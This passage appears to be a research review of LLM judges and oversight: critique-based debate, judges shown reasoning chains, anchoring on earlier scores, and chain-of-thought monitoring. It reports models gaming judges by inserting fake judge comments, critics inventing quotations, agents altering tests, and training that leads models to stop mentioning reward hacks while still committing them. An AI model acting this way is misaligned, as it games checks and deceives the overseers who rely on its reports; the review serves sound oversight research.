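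In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without rebuttals, so one independent critique provided almost all of the benefit. Advisers may not need to argue against each other either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two advisers try to resolve their disagreement. Weaker model judges were more accurate with the collaborative method in 10 of 12 conditions.

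### When the critic learns to persuade the judge

Advisers may behave differently once developers train them to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its solution correct. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique from the same Gemini model, which was rewarded for the critique when the judge rejected the solution.

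Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It declared problems flawed and inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The modest difference between the first two matters less than what happened after the peak, when accuracy declined without the critic but held up with it.

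This gain came even though the judge could see the whole problem and solution, which judges in most of the 2024 experiments could not. One likely reason is that training gave the solver a growing incentive to mislead, so an opponent had more to expose. Mathematics also gives a judge definite steps to check, so the result may not carry over to questions of taste or policy.

The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward led those critics to quibble anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge.

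Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but did not affect the standard judge. Elasky's finding that rebuttals are unnecessary may therefore hold only when the critic is fairly honest or the judge can check its claims. A weak judge facing a critic trained to win has a greater need for someone to point out fake quotations.

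## Model judges shown the reasoning behind an answer

Kenton and colleagues rewarded their solver for persuading a judge. A model usually writes its reasoning chain while working out an answer, without a judge in mind, and a developer decides later whether the judge should see it.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had language models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning chain behind them. The questions came from four standard datasets, 500 from each: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (answers that combine several facts), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). In the main experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answered the questions, relying on memory for the factual ones.

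Tu and colleagues used ten models as judges, six of which also judged the competition problems. They classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong, based on their size and how well they answered the questions themselves, and the other seven, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM-4 families, as weak. All ten are older than today's leading models.

Each judge had to reply with a single word, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. A reply of "uncertain" therefore did not necessarily mean that the judge had found an error. In the results below, a judge "catches" a wrong answer or "rejects" a correct one whenever it replies "uncertain".

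### Stricter judges, but not more discerning ones

Tu and colleagues report wrongly approved answers as a share of all 500 answers, which doesn't show what share of the wrong answers each judge caught. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B gave 116 correct answers (23.2%) and 384 wrong ones. The table uses these counts to recalculate the published results for six of the judges. It adds d′, which measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from correct ones, and c, which is lower when a judge is more willing to reject answers. Each cell gives the result without the reasoning chain, then with it.

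| Judge | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | 0.5 → 1.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 42% → 26% | 6% → 6% | 1.35 → 0.89 | 0.9 → 1.1 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 81% → 43% | 25% → 15% | 1.54 → 0.87 | −0.1 → 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
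| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | 0.4 → −0.6 |

All seven weak judges caught fewer wrong answers when they saw the reasoning behind an answer. Qwen3-8B approved 170 wrong answers that it had doubted without the reasoning. One question was who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" was. The reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, suggested the girl might be a fan, and settled on a name. It then repeated the name and the guess about the fan as facts. The name was wrong, but after the first mistake each step was consistent with the one before, and a judge that doesn't know the answer can check only that consistency.

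Among the strong judges, Claude and DeepSeek became much more likely to reject answers after seeing the chain, with no sign that they had become better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Claude's catch rate rose by 21 percentage points, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the chain to find errors they had overlooked, but d′ fell slightly for Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o.

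With only 116 correct answers, the small falls in d′ for the strong judges could be due to chance, and the true effect could even be a modest gain. The larger fall for GLM4-Z1-32B is unlikely to be due to chance. d′ fell for all ten judges on this dataset, but they judged the same answers, so the ten results are not independent. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o and DeepSeek again caught more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones when shown the chain, and d′ fell by about 0.3 for both.

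Claude's overall accuracy on Natural Questions nevertheless rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. If half of the answers had been correct and Claude had caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%. At those rates, seeing the chain would improve Claude's accuracy only if more than about 62% of the answers were wrong.

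A developer who cares mainly about catching errors might still accept 40 more rejections of correct answers if the judge also caught 81 more errors. But telling the judge to approve fewer answers might have much the same effect without showing it the reasoning chain, and Tu and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

### Why a chain can discredit a correct answer

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Tu and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, without checking the steps. As a result, although sound reasoning often indicates a correct answer, a flaw in the reasoning is weaker evidence of a wrong one. A judge that rejects an answer because of a real mistake in the reasoning may therefore reject a correct answer.

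The chain can also contain doubts that the answer leaves out. When Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States, it answered 1958, while the dataset's answer was 1957. It had mentioned in its chain that some sources might give 1957 for the first import. A judge that reads this has a good reason to withhold approval. But a model may also consider alternatives before giving a correct answer, and a judge that treats every sign of hesitation as a warning will reject many of those answers.

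When a model answers a factual question from memory, its reasoning usually contains nothing the judge can look up, unlike the quotations that helped Jain's fact-checkers. If the model recalls the wrong album, the reasoning only repeats that error at greater length. Tu and colleagues doubt that a judge unable to determine whether an answer is correct can reliably assess the reasoning behind it, since that requires checking several claims and the links between them.

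### Arithmetic and competition problems

A chain of reasoning for a mathematics problem contains steps that the judge can check without outside knowledge. It also supplies intermediate work that the judges in this experiment could not do themselves, because they had to give their verdict immediately.

Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the GSM8K problems correctly. When it judged those answers, its verdicts were right 75.2% of the time without the reasoning chain and 94.6% with it. The second figure is barely higher than the 94.0% that a judge would get by approving every answer. With the chain, Qwen3-8B rejected only one correct answer instead of 112, but it caught only 4 of the 30 wrong answers instead of 18.

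Seeing the chain may still have helped the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones. Its d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.7, though the 1.7 is based on four caught errors and one false alarm. The judge that saw the chain would probably be the better choice for scoring the answering model reliably, but it would be much worse for finding the wrong answers.

Tu and colleagues also made a balanced set from the competition problems, with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers. After reading the chains, Qwen3-8B caught 11 of the wrong answers, down from 33, and rejected none of the correct ones, down from eight. Claude caught 32 wrong answers, up from 21, but rejected 15 correct ones, up from two. GPT-4o caught 69 wrong answers without the chains and 64 with them. Only Llama3-8B both caught more wrong answers and rejected fewer correct ones, and its results on the full set of 500 problems don't show the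 same pattern.

### Chains from a stronger model

The strong judges' higher catch rates depended on which model had written the chain. Tu and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions experiment with answers from two larger Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1. The catch rates below, again calculated from the published results, are listed first without the chain and then with it.

| Model that answered | Share of answers correct | Caught by Qwen3-8B | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
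|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 50% → 14% | 70% → 71% | 55% → 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 49% → 13% | 71% → 63% | 51% → 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 43% → 9% | 68% → 62% | 52% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 77% → 9% | 83% → 13% | 82% → 6% |

DeepSeek's chains misled all six judges that saw them. Claude caught 37% of wrong answers, down from 88%, and rejected 22% of correct ones, up from 8%. Unlike the changes with Qwen3-8B's chains, this was a clear loss of discrimination. Claude's d′ fell from about 2.6 to 0.4, so it could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones.

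All of these judges did well when they saw only the answers, so DeepSeek's answers were not unusually convincing in themselves. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains seemed plausible and well structured even when the answer was wrong, but they did not test this. If they are right, strong judges caught more of Qwen3-8B's errors partly because a weak model's chain shows where the model is guessing. Michael and colleagues' judges benefited in a similar way from GPT-4's clumsy arguments for wrong answers. The benefit would then shrink as answering models improve, and current models are far more capable than any in this experiment.

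Claude's large gain on Qwen3-8B's answers also looks less typical when compared with its results on Qwen3-32B's. Without the chains, Claude approved 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 12% of Qwen3-32B's, even though more of Qwen3-32B's were correct. It already caught nearly all of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, but it also rejected 71% of the correct ones. With the chains, it rejected 79% of the correct ones and caught hardly any more errors.

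### Irrelevant sentences in the chain

To find out what judges respond to in a reasoning chain, Tu and colleagues edited Qwen3-8B's chains and left the answers unchanged. In some versions they inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In others they made one or more of these sentences false. The questions came from Natural Questions, and Qwen3-8B answered 44.8% of them correctly. The table shows the share of answers that four judges approved.

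| Judge | Answer only | Original chain | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | One false sentence at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

With the irrelevant sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B approved about as many answers as it had without a chain. DeepSeek approved only 5 of the 500 answers, although 224 were correct. Its strictness towards natural chains therefore seems to come more from a strong reaction to anything odd in the text than from careful checking of the steps.

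A judge could reasonably become less certain when reasoning about a pop song mentions the number of bones in the body, since the model might have malfunctioned. But the judge only had to decide whether the answer was correct, and the sentences had no bearing on that.

Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy influence judges, but in these results the interruption mattered much more than the falsehood. Adding four true sentences at the start lowered approval by 30 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, and making one of them false lowered it by only another 2 to 5 points. Making more of them false had no consistent effect. The false sentences were irrelevant to the question, so the experiment does not show how well judges notice a false step that the answer depends on, which is the kind of error an evaluator most needs to find.

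For Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, the same sentences had much less effect at the end of the chain than at the start. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who distrusts a whole argument after an early mistake but forgives a late one. If judges treat real errors the same way, they could easily approve a chain whose only error is in the last step.

### A judge's own reasoning

The judges in these experiments gave their verdicts without reasoning first, because Tu and colleagues wanted to limit computation. Most current models can reason before they answer, which differs from reading someone else's reasoning. An accountant who calculates the tax independently has a second figure to compare with the system's, which an accountant who only reads the system's calculation lacks.

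Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested how well small Qwen3 models chose the better of two responses, with and without reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest, a 4-billion-parameter model, by 10.5 percentage points and used about 1.8 times as much computation. Seven worked examples raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation. On the hardest comparisons between chat responses, reasoning raised accuracy from 60% to 79%, but the smallest model stayed below 50%, worse than guessing, even with reasoning.

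Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to irrelevant features. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse response with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without. This is encouraging for judges that read long chains of reasoning, but padding is a much cruder way to persuade a judge than a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

Stronger models may gain less from reasoning when the task is easy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for judges that classify responses as right or wrong. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, which left little room for improvement, and the amount of reasoning affected neither their accuracy nor their leniency. Changing the model shifted leniency by an average of 23 percentage points.

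A judge's reasoning may matter most when the judge has to work out what a good answer would contain. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small judges that reasoned little gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive judges, as long as they had a rubric listing what earns points. Without the rubric, scores rose, the judges disagreed more, and the amount of reasoning mattered.

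Reasoning by the judge does not guarantee an independent check, however. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked model judges to compare summaries and explain their choices, and attached misleading labels to some of them. The labels influenced the explanations as well as the verdicts, so some judges were justifying what the label suggested. To prevent this, the researchers made judges proceed as follows:

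1. The judge writes notes on each summary for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and cites passages from the source.
2. The researchers lock the notes so that the judge cannot change them.
3. The judge scores each summary using only the locked notes.
4. The scores determine the ranking.

This made the judges' rankings and explanations depend much less on the labels. The lock has the same purpose as the first step of linear sequential unmasking, in which a fingerprint examiner documents the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's.

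Writing the chain behind an answer can affect a model's judgment of that answer as much as reading the chain does. When Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to judge its answers immediately after writing them, it approved 61.4%. As a separate judge, it approved 61.7% when it saw the chain and 53.7% when it saw only the answer. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, but the chain made little difference for Qwen3-32B. A developer who starts a new session to get a fresh opinion may gain little if that session includes the old chain.

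Neither Tu and colleagues nor Jayarao and colleagues tested judges that both reason for themselves and see the answerer's chain of reasoning. Such judges' own reasoning might keep the chain from misleading them, or they might rely on the chain instead of reasoning for themselves. The second possibility is a serious concern because Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss-20B judge often stopped working through problems once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. A cautious design would have the judge solve the problem and record a verdict before it sees the chain. The developer could then count how often the chain corrected the judge and how often it misled it.

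### Reasoning as evidence of what a model did

A developer may also want to know how a model reached its result. For example, a coding agent told to fix a program until it passes a set of tests might change the tests instead. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The agent might write in its chain of thought that it will change the tests because the bug is too hard to fix. A judge that reads this would learn of the plan to change the tests, which a report of passed tests would not reveal.

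For this purpose, the judge treats the chain of reasoning as a record of what the model did, and doesn't need to be convinced by its argument. An accountant could use a tax system's notes in the same way. If the system wrote that it couldn't open the invoices and reused last year's figure, the accountant would have a strong reason to reject the result, even if the figure looked sensible.

Models that monitor other models commonly read both the actions and the reasoning used to plan them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* calls written reasoning a promising new way to monitor models, since checking increasingly complex actions by hand is unlikely to remain practical. Monitors that read the reasoning could be "far more accurate" at detecting misbehaviour than monitors that saw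 only the actions, according to the OpenAI researchers' summary of their results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a chain can provide useful evidence even when it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. If the coding agent mentions the tests' location several times without saying why, a monitor can take that as a reason to inspect the files.

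One way to measure how much a chain reveals is to change something in the model's input and see whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the result. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score of this kind:

score = share of successful runs that the monitor flags ÷ smallest share of those successes that the change must have caused, up to a maximum of 1.

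Suppose a model passes a test in 40% of runs normally and in 80% when the input contains a hint. The hint must account for at least half of the successes in the runs with the hint. If the monitor attributes 40% of those successes to the hint, its score is 0.8 (0.4 / 0.5). Like a catch rate, the score should be reported with a false alarm rate, because a monitor that credited the hint in every run would get the maximum score.

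Separate judges could do the two kinds of check. One would assess the answer without seeing the chain, so a persuasive rationale could not sway it. The other would read the chain only for signs of misconduct and would not have to decide whether the answer was right. Tu and colleagues' results support withholding the chain from the first judge when the answerer is a strong model, but none of these studies tested the whole arrangement.

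### When models learn not to mention a shortcut

If a model mentions a shortcut in its chain of thought, that is strong evidence that it took one, but finding no mention is reassuring only if models usually disclose their shortcuts. In July 2025, about forty researchers from AI companies and other organisations called the ability to monitor reasoning a new and fragile opportunity, according to TNW (2026). It is fragile partly because a model penalised for writing about shortcuts may stop mentioning them but still take them.

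Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this seems to have happened. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over training, and words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change.

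The model did not take fewer shortcuts either. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning, and the number the model left undisclosed rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied entirely on what the model disclosed could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the beginning and 64% at the end.

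The change also means a developer can conclude less from a chain with no mention of a hack. Suppose 10% of a model's runs contain a hack, and a monitor flags every hack the model mentions and nothing else. If 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned, about 1.2% of the runs the monitor clears contain a hack. If 36.4% go unmentioned, that share rises to about 3.9%.

This was one small run, and training does not always have this effect. According to *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, earlier findings are inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, makes reasoning harder to monitor. But the OpenAI researchers quoted by thezvi also found that direct pressure on the reasoning could quickly lead models to hide their intentions while continuing to hack.

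Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning as they improve. AISI found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on its tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model with this ability could work out a fairly complicated shortcut without leaving any trace of it in its chain of thought, even if nobody had trained it to hide its reasoning.

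## Model judges shown an earlier score or label

An earlier score, unlike a reasoning chain, gives a judge no steps or evidence to check. Judges often see earlier scores because many systems have a model revise a draft until a judge passes it, and the record of the last attempt can stay in the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether such a record changes the score judges give an unaltered text.

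### A random score below the pass mark

The experiment used 20 texts, five each from summarising, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 had written them to be competent but not exceptional. Judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and 4 or more counted as a pass. They did so under three conditions:

1. The judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guidance.
2. The judge also saw a note that the text was a revision.
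3. The note also gave the number of the attempt and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark, unrelated to the quality of the text, but the judges did not know that. Eight models scored every text many times under each condition and produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
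|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight judges, the fall in score was larger than chance would explain, though only barely for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. There are many scores, but they all concern the same 20 texts. On a different set of similar texts, Claude's average fall could plausibly be from 0.25 to 1.14.

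The average fall was only 0.05 for code review, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers.

A lower pass rate means more rounds of revision. Suppose 60% of drafts pass when the judge sees no earlier score and 38% pass when it does, and revision itself doesn't change a draft's chances. An answer would then need about 2.05 evaluations on average if the judge sees the earlier score in every round after the first, compared with 1.67 if it never does.

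The experiment shows that the judges' scores depended on the note. It does not show that the scores became less accurate, because the texts had no agreed correct score. If Claude was too lenient to begin with, a general fall in its scores could have made them more accurate.

### The score or the rest of the note

The design cannot show how much of the fall the earlier score caused, because the third condition also added an attempt number and changed the layout of the note. A judge might mark a text down because it is a fourth attempt. To separate these effects, researchers would need an otherwise identical note with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

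All the earlier scores were also below the pass mark. A judge would give lower scores whether it moved towards the earlier score or graded previously failed text more strictly. Showing the judge high earlier scores would distinguish the two, since only a judge that moves towards the earlier score would then give higher scores.

Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the earlier score they showed GPT-4.1. The model gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 without a note, 4.80 when the note mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. Changing that earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, so the presence of a score mattered more than its value.

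For one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's score did rise with the earlier score, by about 0.27 per point. If the relationship was linear, GPT-4.1 gave the summary about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.2 after 3.9, compared with 4.25 without a note. The attempt number was the same throughout, so the earlier score must have caused this difference. This is anchoring in the same sense as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Only one text showed each pattern, so we can't tell which is more common.

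### Wrong labels on real messages

The researchers also used 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 wrongly. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again.

Without a note, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the 222 errors. It corrected 23.0% when the note mentioned a revision but no label, and only 11.3% when the note included the original wrong label. When the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the note for the other 219 messages, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a note, but it gave 17 of them (10.2%) the wrong label it was shown.

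This note also contained more than the label, but the label very probably caused most of the extra errors. Each message had two possible wrong labels, and the one in the note accounted for 7.3 of the 7.8 percentage points of extra errors. An attempt number could make a judge change its answer, but it could not indicate which wrong label to choose.

GPT-4.1 was a poor check on Llama-3-8B even when it wasn't shown Llama-3-8B's label. It still gave the same wrong label to 65.8% of the 222 messages. Across all 441 messages, it was right about 49% of the time, no more often than Llama-3-8B.

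Every label in these notes was wrong, so the experiment measured only the harm of showing labels. In ordinary use, about half of Llama-3-8B's labels would be right, and showing those would presumably help. GPT-4.1 made 23 fewer corrections when it saw the wrong labels. To offset that in overall accuracy, the right labels would have to raise its accuracy on the other 219 messages from 76% to about 87%, which seems possible. But GPT-4.1 would still correct only half as many errors as it would without seeing labels.

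### Earlier verdicts on code and other people's opinions

An earlier label can also strongly affect models that judge code, although the effect on code review in the main experiment was small. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. They told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable", or that the code had passed or failed earlier checks. On average, the difference between a model's catch rates with the reassuring and alarming versions was 23.5% of its catch rate with neither.

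The researchers also measured false alarms, using 435 flawed pieces of code and 435 sound counterparts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more flaws when the earlier verdict was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe", but its false alarm rate was also 32 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, with a catch rate 9 points lower and a false alarm rate 11 points lower after "vulnerable" than after "safe". Across the models, the two rates rose or fell together by similar amounts, so the earlier verdict changed how readily the models reported a flaw, not how well they could distinguish flawed code from sound code.

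Judges can also react in opposite directions to other people's opinions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers with and without the views of six named people, who were all right, all wrong or evenly split. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, perhaps because an answer seems worse beside six correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

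An average across several judges could therefore show no effect even if most of them were biased. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge rate the answer alone first and then report whether the discussion changes its rating.

### Warnings and step-by-step analysis

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether either of two prompts would limit the fall in GPT-4.1's score: an instruction to analyse the text against each criterion before scoring, and a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes about revisions. Neither reduced the fall on the one summary they tested.

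| Instruction | Score without a note | Score with an earlier score in the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Ignore the metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was high or low, but GPT-4.1 still marked the summary down when it saw one. The warning also made GPT-4.1 more generous when there was no note, so a developer who compared only the 4.04 with the original 4.25 would wrongly conclude that the warning had removed half of the bias.

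The warning worked better on the labelled messages. Among those that Llama-3-8B had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% with or without a wrong label in the note. It changed 4.3% of its correct judgements to the wrong label, compared with 10.2% without the warning. Step-by-step analysis had no clear benefit. Accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 62.6%, and GPT-4.1 changed 13.4% of its correct judgements to the wrong label.

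Even the warning only partly helped on the messages that Llama-3-8B had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of these errors without the label and 22.5% with it. Step-by-step analysis raised the rate without the label to 36.9%, the best result of all, but the rate with the label stayed at 22.5%.

Other research on anchoring in language models is somewhat more favourable to reasoning. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced anchoring more than any other remedy tested, though no remedy eliminated it. Training a model to reason may reduce anchoring more than telling it to analyse, but DeepSeek-R1's scores fell by 0.27 despite such training. A judge can also write an analysis that merely justifies the earlier verdict, as some did when Tapwal and colleagues attached misleading labels to summaries. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*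 (2024), step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor had little effect on anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but showing both a high and a low anchor helped somewhat.

A warning may work better if it names a specific fault. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges check whether the technical standards cited in answers were still in force. The judges saw summaries of the older and newer documents, plus a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half the record's entries, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table gives results without the record, with the record alone, and with the record plus a warning that it was incomplete. The false alarms are for 48 older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

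| Judge | Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | False alarms, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 1 → 22 | 6 → 0 → 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 → 9 → 23 | 8 → 0 → 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 → 9 → 17 | 9 → 4 → 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 → 0 → 5 | 6 → 0 → 1 |

With the warning, three of the four judges again caught most of the errors they had been missing, but most of their false alarms also returned. These judges apparently went from relying on the record to disregarding it, although the best policy was to weigh each entry against the documents. Shah and colleagues point out that their warning was true and specific, and that the judges could see evidence that contradicted the record. Either difference might explain why this warning worked better than the one about earlier scores.

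Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is a more direct safeguard than any instruction, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it where the system allows. A judge also sees its own earlier scores when it scores several qualities in one reply. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that scoring each quality of an essay in a separate call halved the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every score.

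### Scored examples

Developers sometimes show a judge a score to teach it how to use the scale. The score belongs to a different piece of work, so it should affect the judge's standard without suggesting a verdict on the work under review.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested whether showing a model judge one scored example improves its accuracy, using about 1,750 queries with four responses each. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 1 to 10, and its judgement counted as right only if the best response got the highest score outright. It was right 71.7% of the time without an example, 73.8% when the example was a poor response, and 72.4% when it was a good one. An example from a different category of task also gave 72.4%, so any benefit probably came from seeing how the scale works in general.

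These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and they disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores per response (81.7% accuracy with a poor example and 81.5% without). Adding one sentence about what to look for in that category of task helped more, raising accuracy to 74.7% with one score and 83.6% with eight.

This test could have missed a benefit because it depends only on which response scores highest. If an example corrected a judge that scored every response two points too low, the same response would usually still score highest.

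In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave models scored examples before asking them to mark 55 scripts of five physics essays each. The models' average mark moved close to the human average, but they still barely agreed with human markers about which scripts were better. Their marks also varied less than the human marks. A judge that marks everything near the average can have a small average error and still be useless for finding weak work.

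Examples that cover the whole scale may work better. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), showing a single model 12 scored essays, two for each possible score, raised its exact agreement with human scores by 4.9 percentage points. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) found that very good or very bad examples could pull a model's grades towards the grade of the latest example. Using a fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay avoided this, which resembles the benefit of showing both a high and a low anchor.

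Another method gives the judge a reference text with a fixed score. In Zeng, Luo and colleagues' *MM-CRITIC* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored critiques from 0 to 10 by comparing each with a reference critique of the same response. GPT-4o wrote the references using correct or reference answers. Every reference counted as an 8, and GPT-4.1 could give a better critique a higher score. This gives the scale a stable point, but the 8 is only a convention, so a critique as weak as a weak reference will also get about 8. Zeng and colleagues claim that this method is more reliable, but they support the claim with individual cases and don't compare scores with and without the references. Longer critiques still tended to score higher.

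### When an earlier score carries information

Unlike a scored example, an earlier score for the same text can be evidence about that text. The earlier scores in the main experiment were random, so they were not evidence, but the judges had no way to know this and may have been rational to lower their own scores.

A genuine score is less useful if the writer has since revised the draft, because it describes the old version. It also adds little if the earlier judge tends to make the same mistakes as the new one, as Llama-3-8B and GPT-4.1 did on the compliance messages.

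An earlier score is most useful when it comes from a competent judge that makes different mistakes, but even then the new judge does not need to see it, because the developer can combine the scores afterwards. Lail and Markham raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% by averaging eight of its scores, each given without seeing the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* cautions that averaging makes a judge's scores more stable but does not correct a judge that is consistently too harsh. Two models in that study agreed equally well with the human ranking of essays, yet their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. The study recommends calibrating each model against 30 to 100 human-scored essays. A developer can do this by adjusting the model's scores afterwards, without putting any earlier score in the prompt.

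If a second judge sees the first judge's score and moves towards it, averaging their scores would count the first one twice. Suppose the first judge gives an answer 3.0 and the second, working alone, would give it 4.2. Their average would be 3.6. If the second judge sees the 3.0 and moves 30% of the way towards it, it gives 3.84, and the average falls to 3.42. The first judge's score then has a weight of 65% instead of 50%. The gap between the scores also shrinks from 1.2 to 0.84, so a developer who sends answers to a person for review when the gap is more than one point would no longer send this one.

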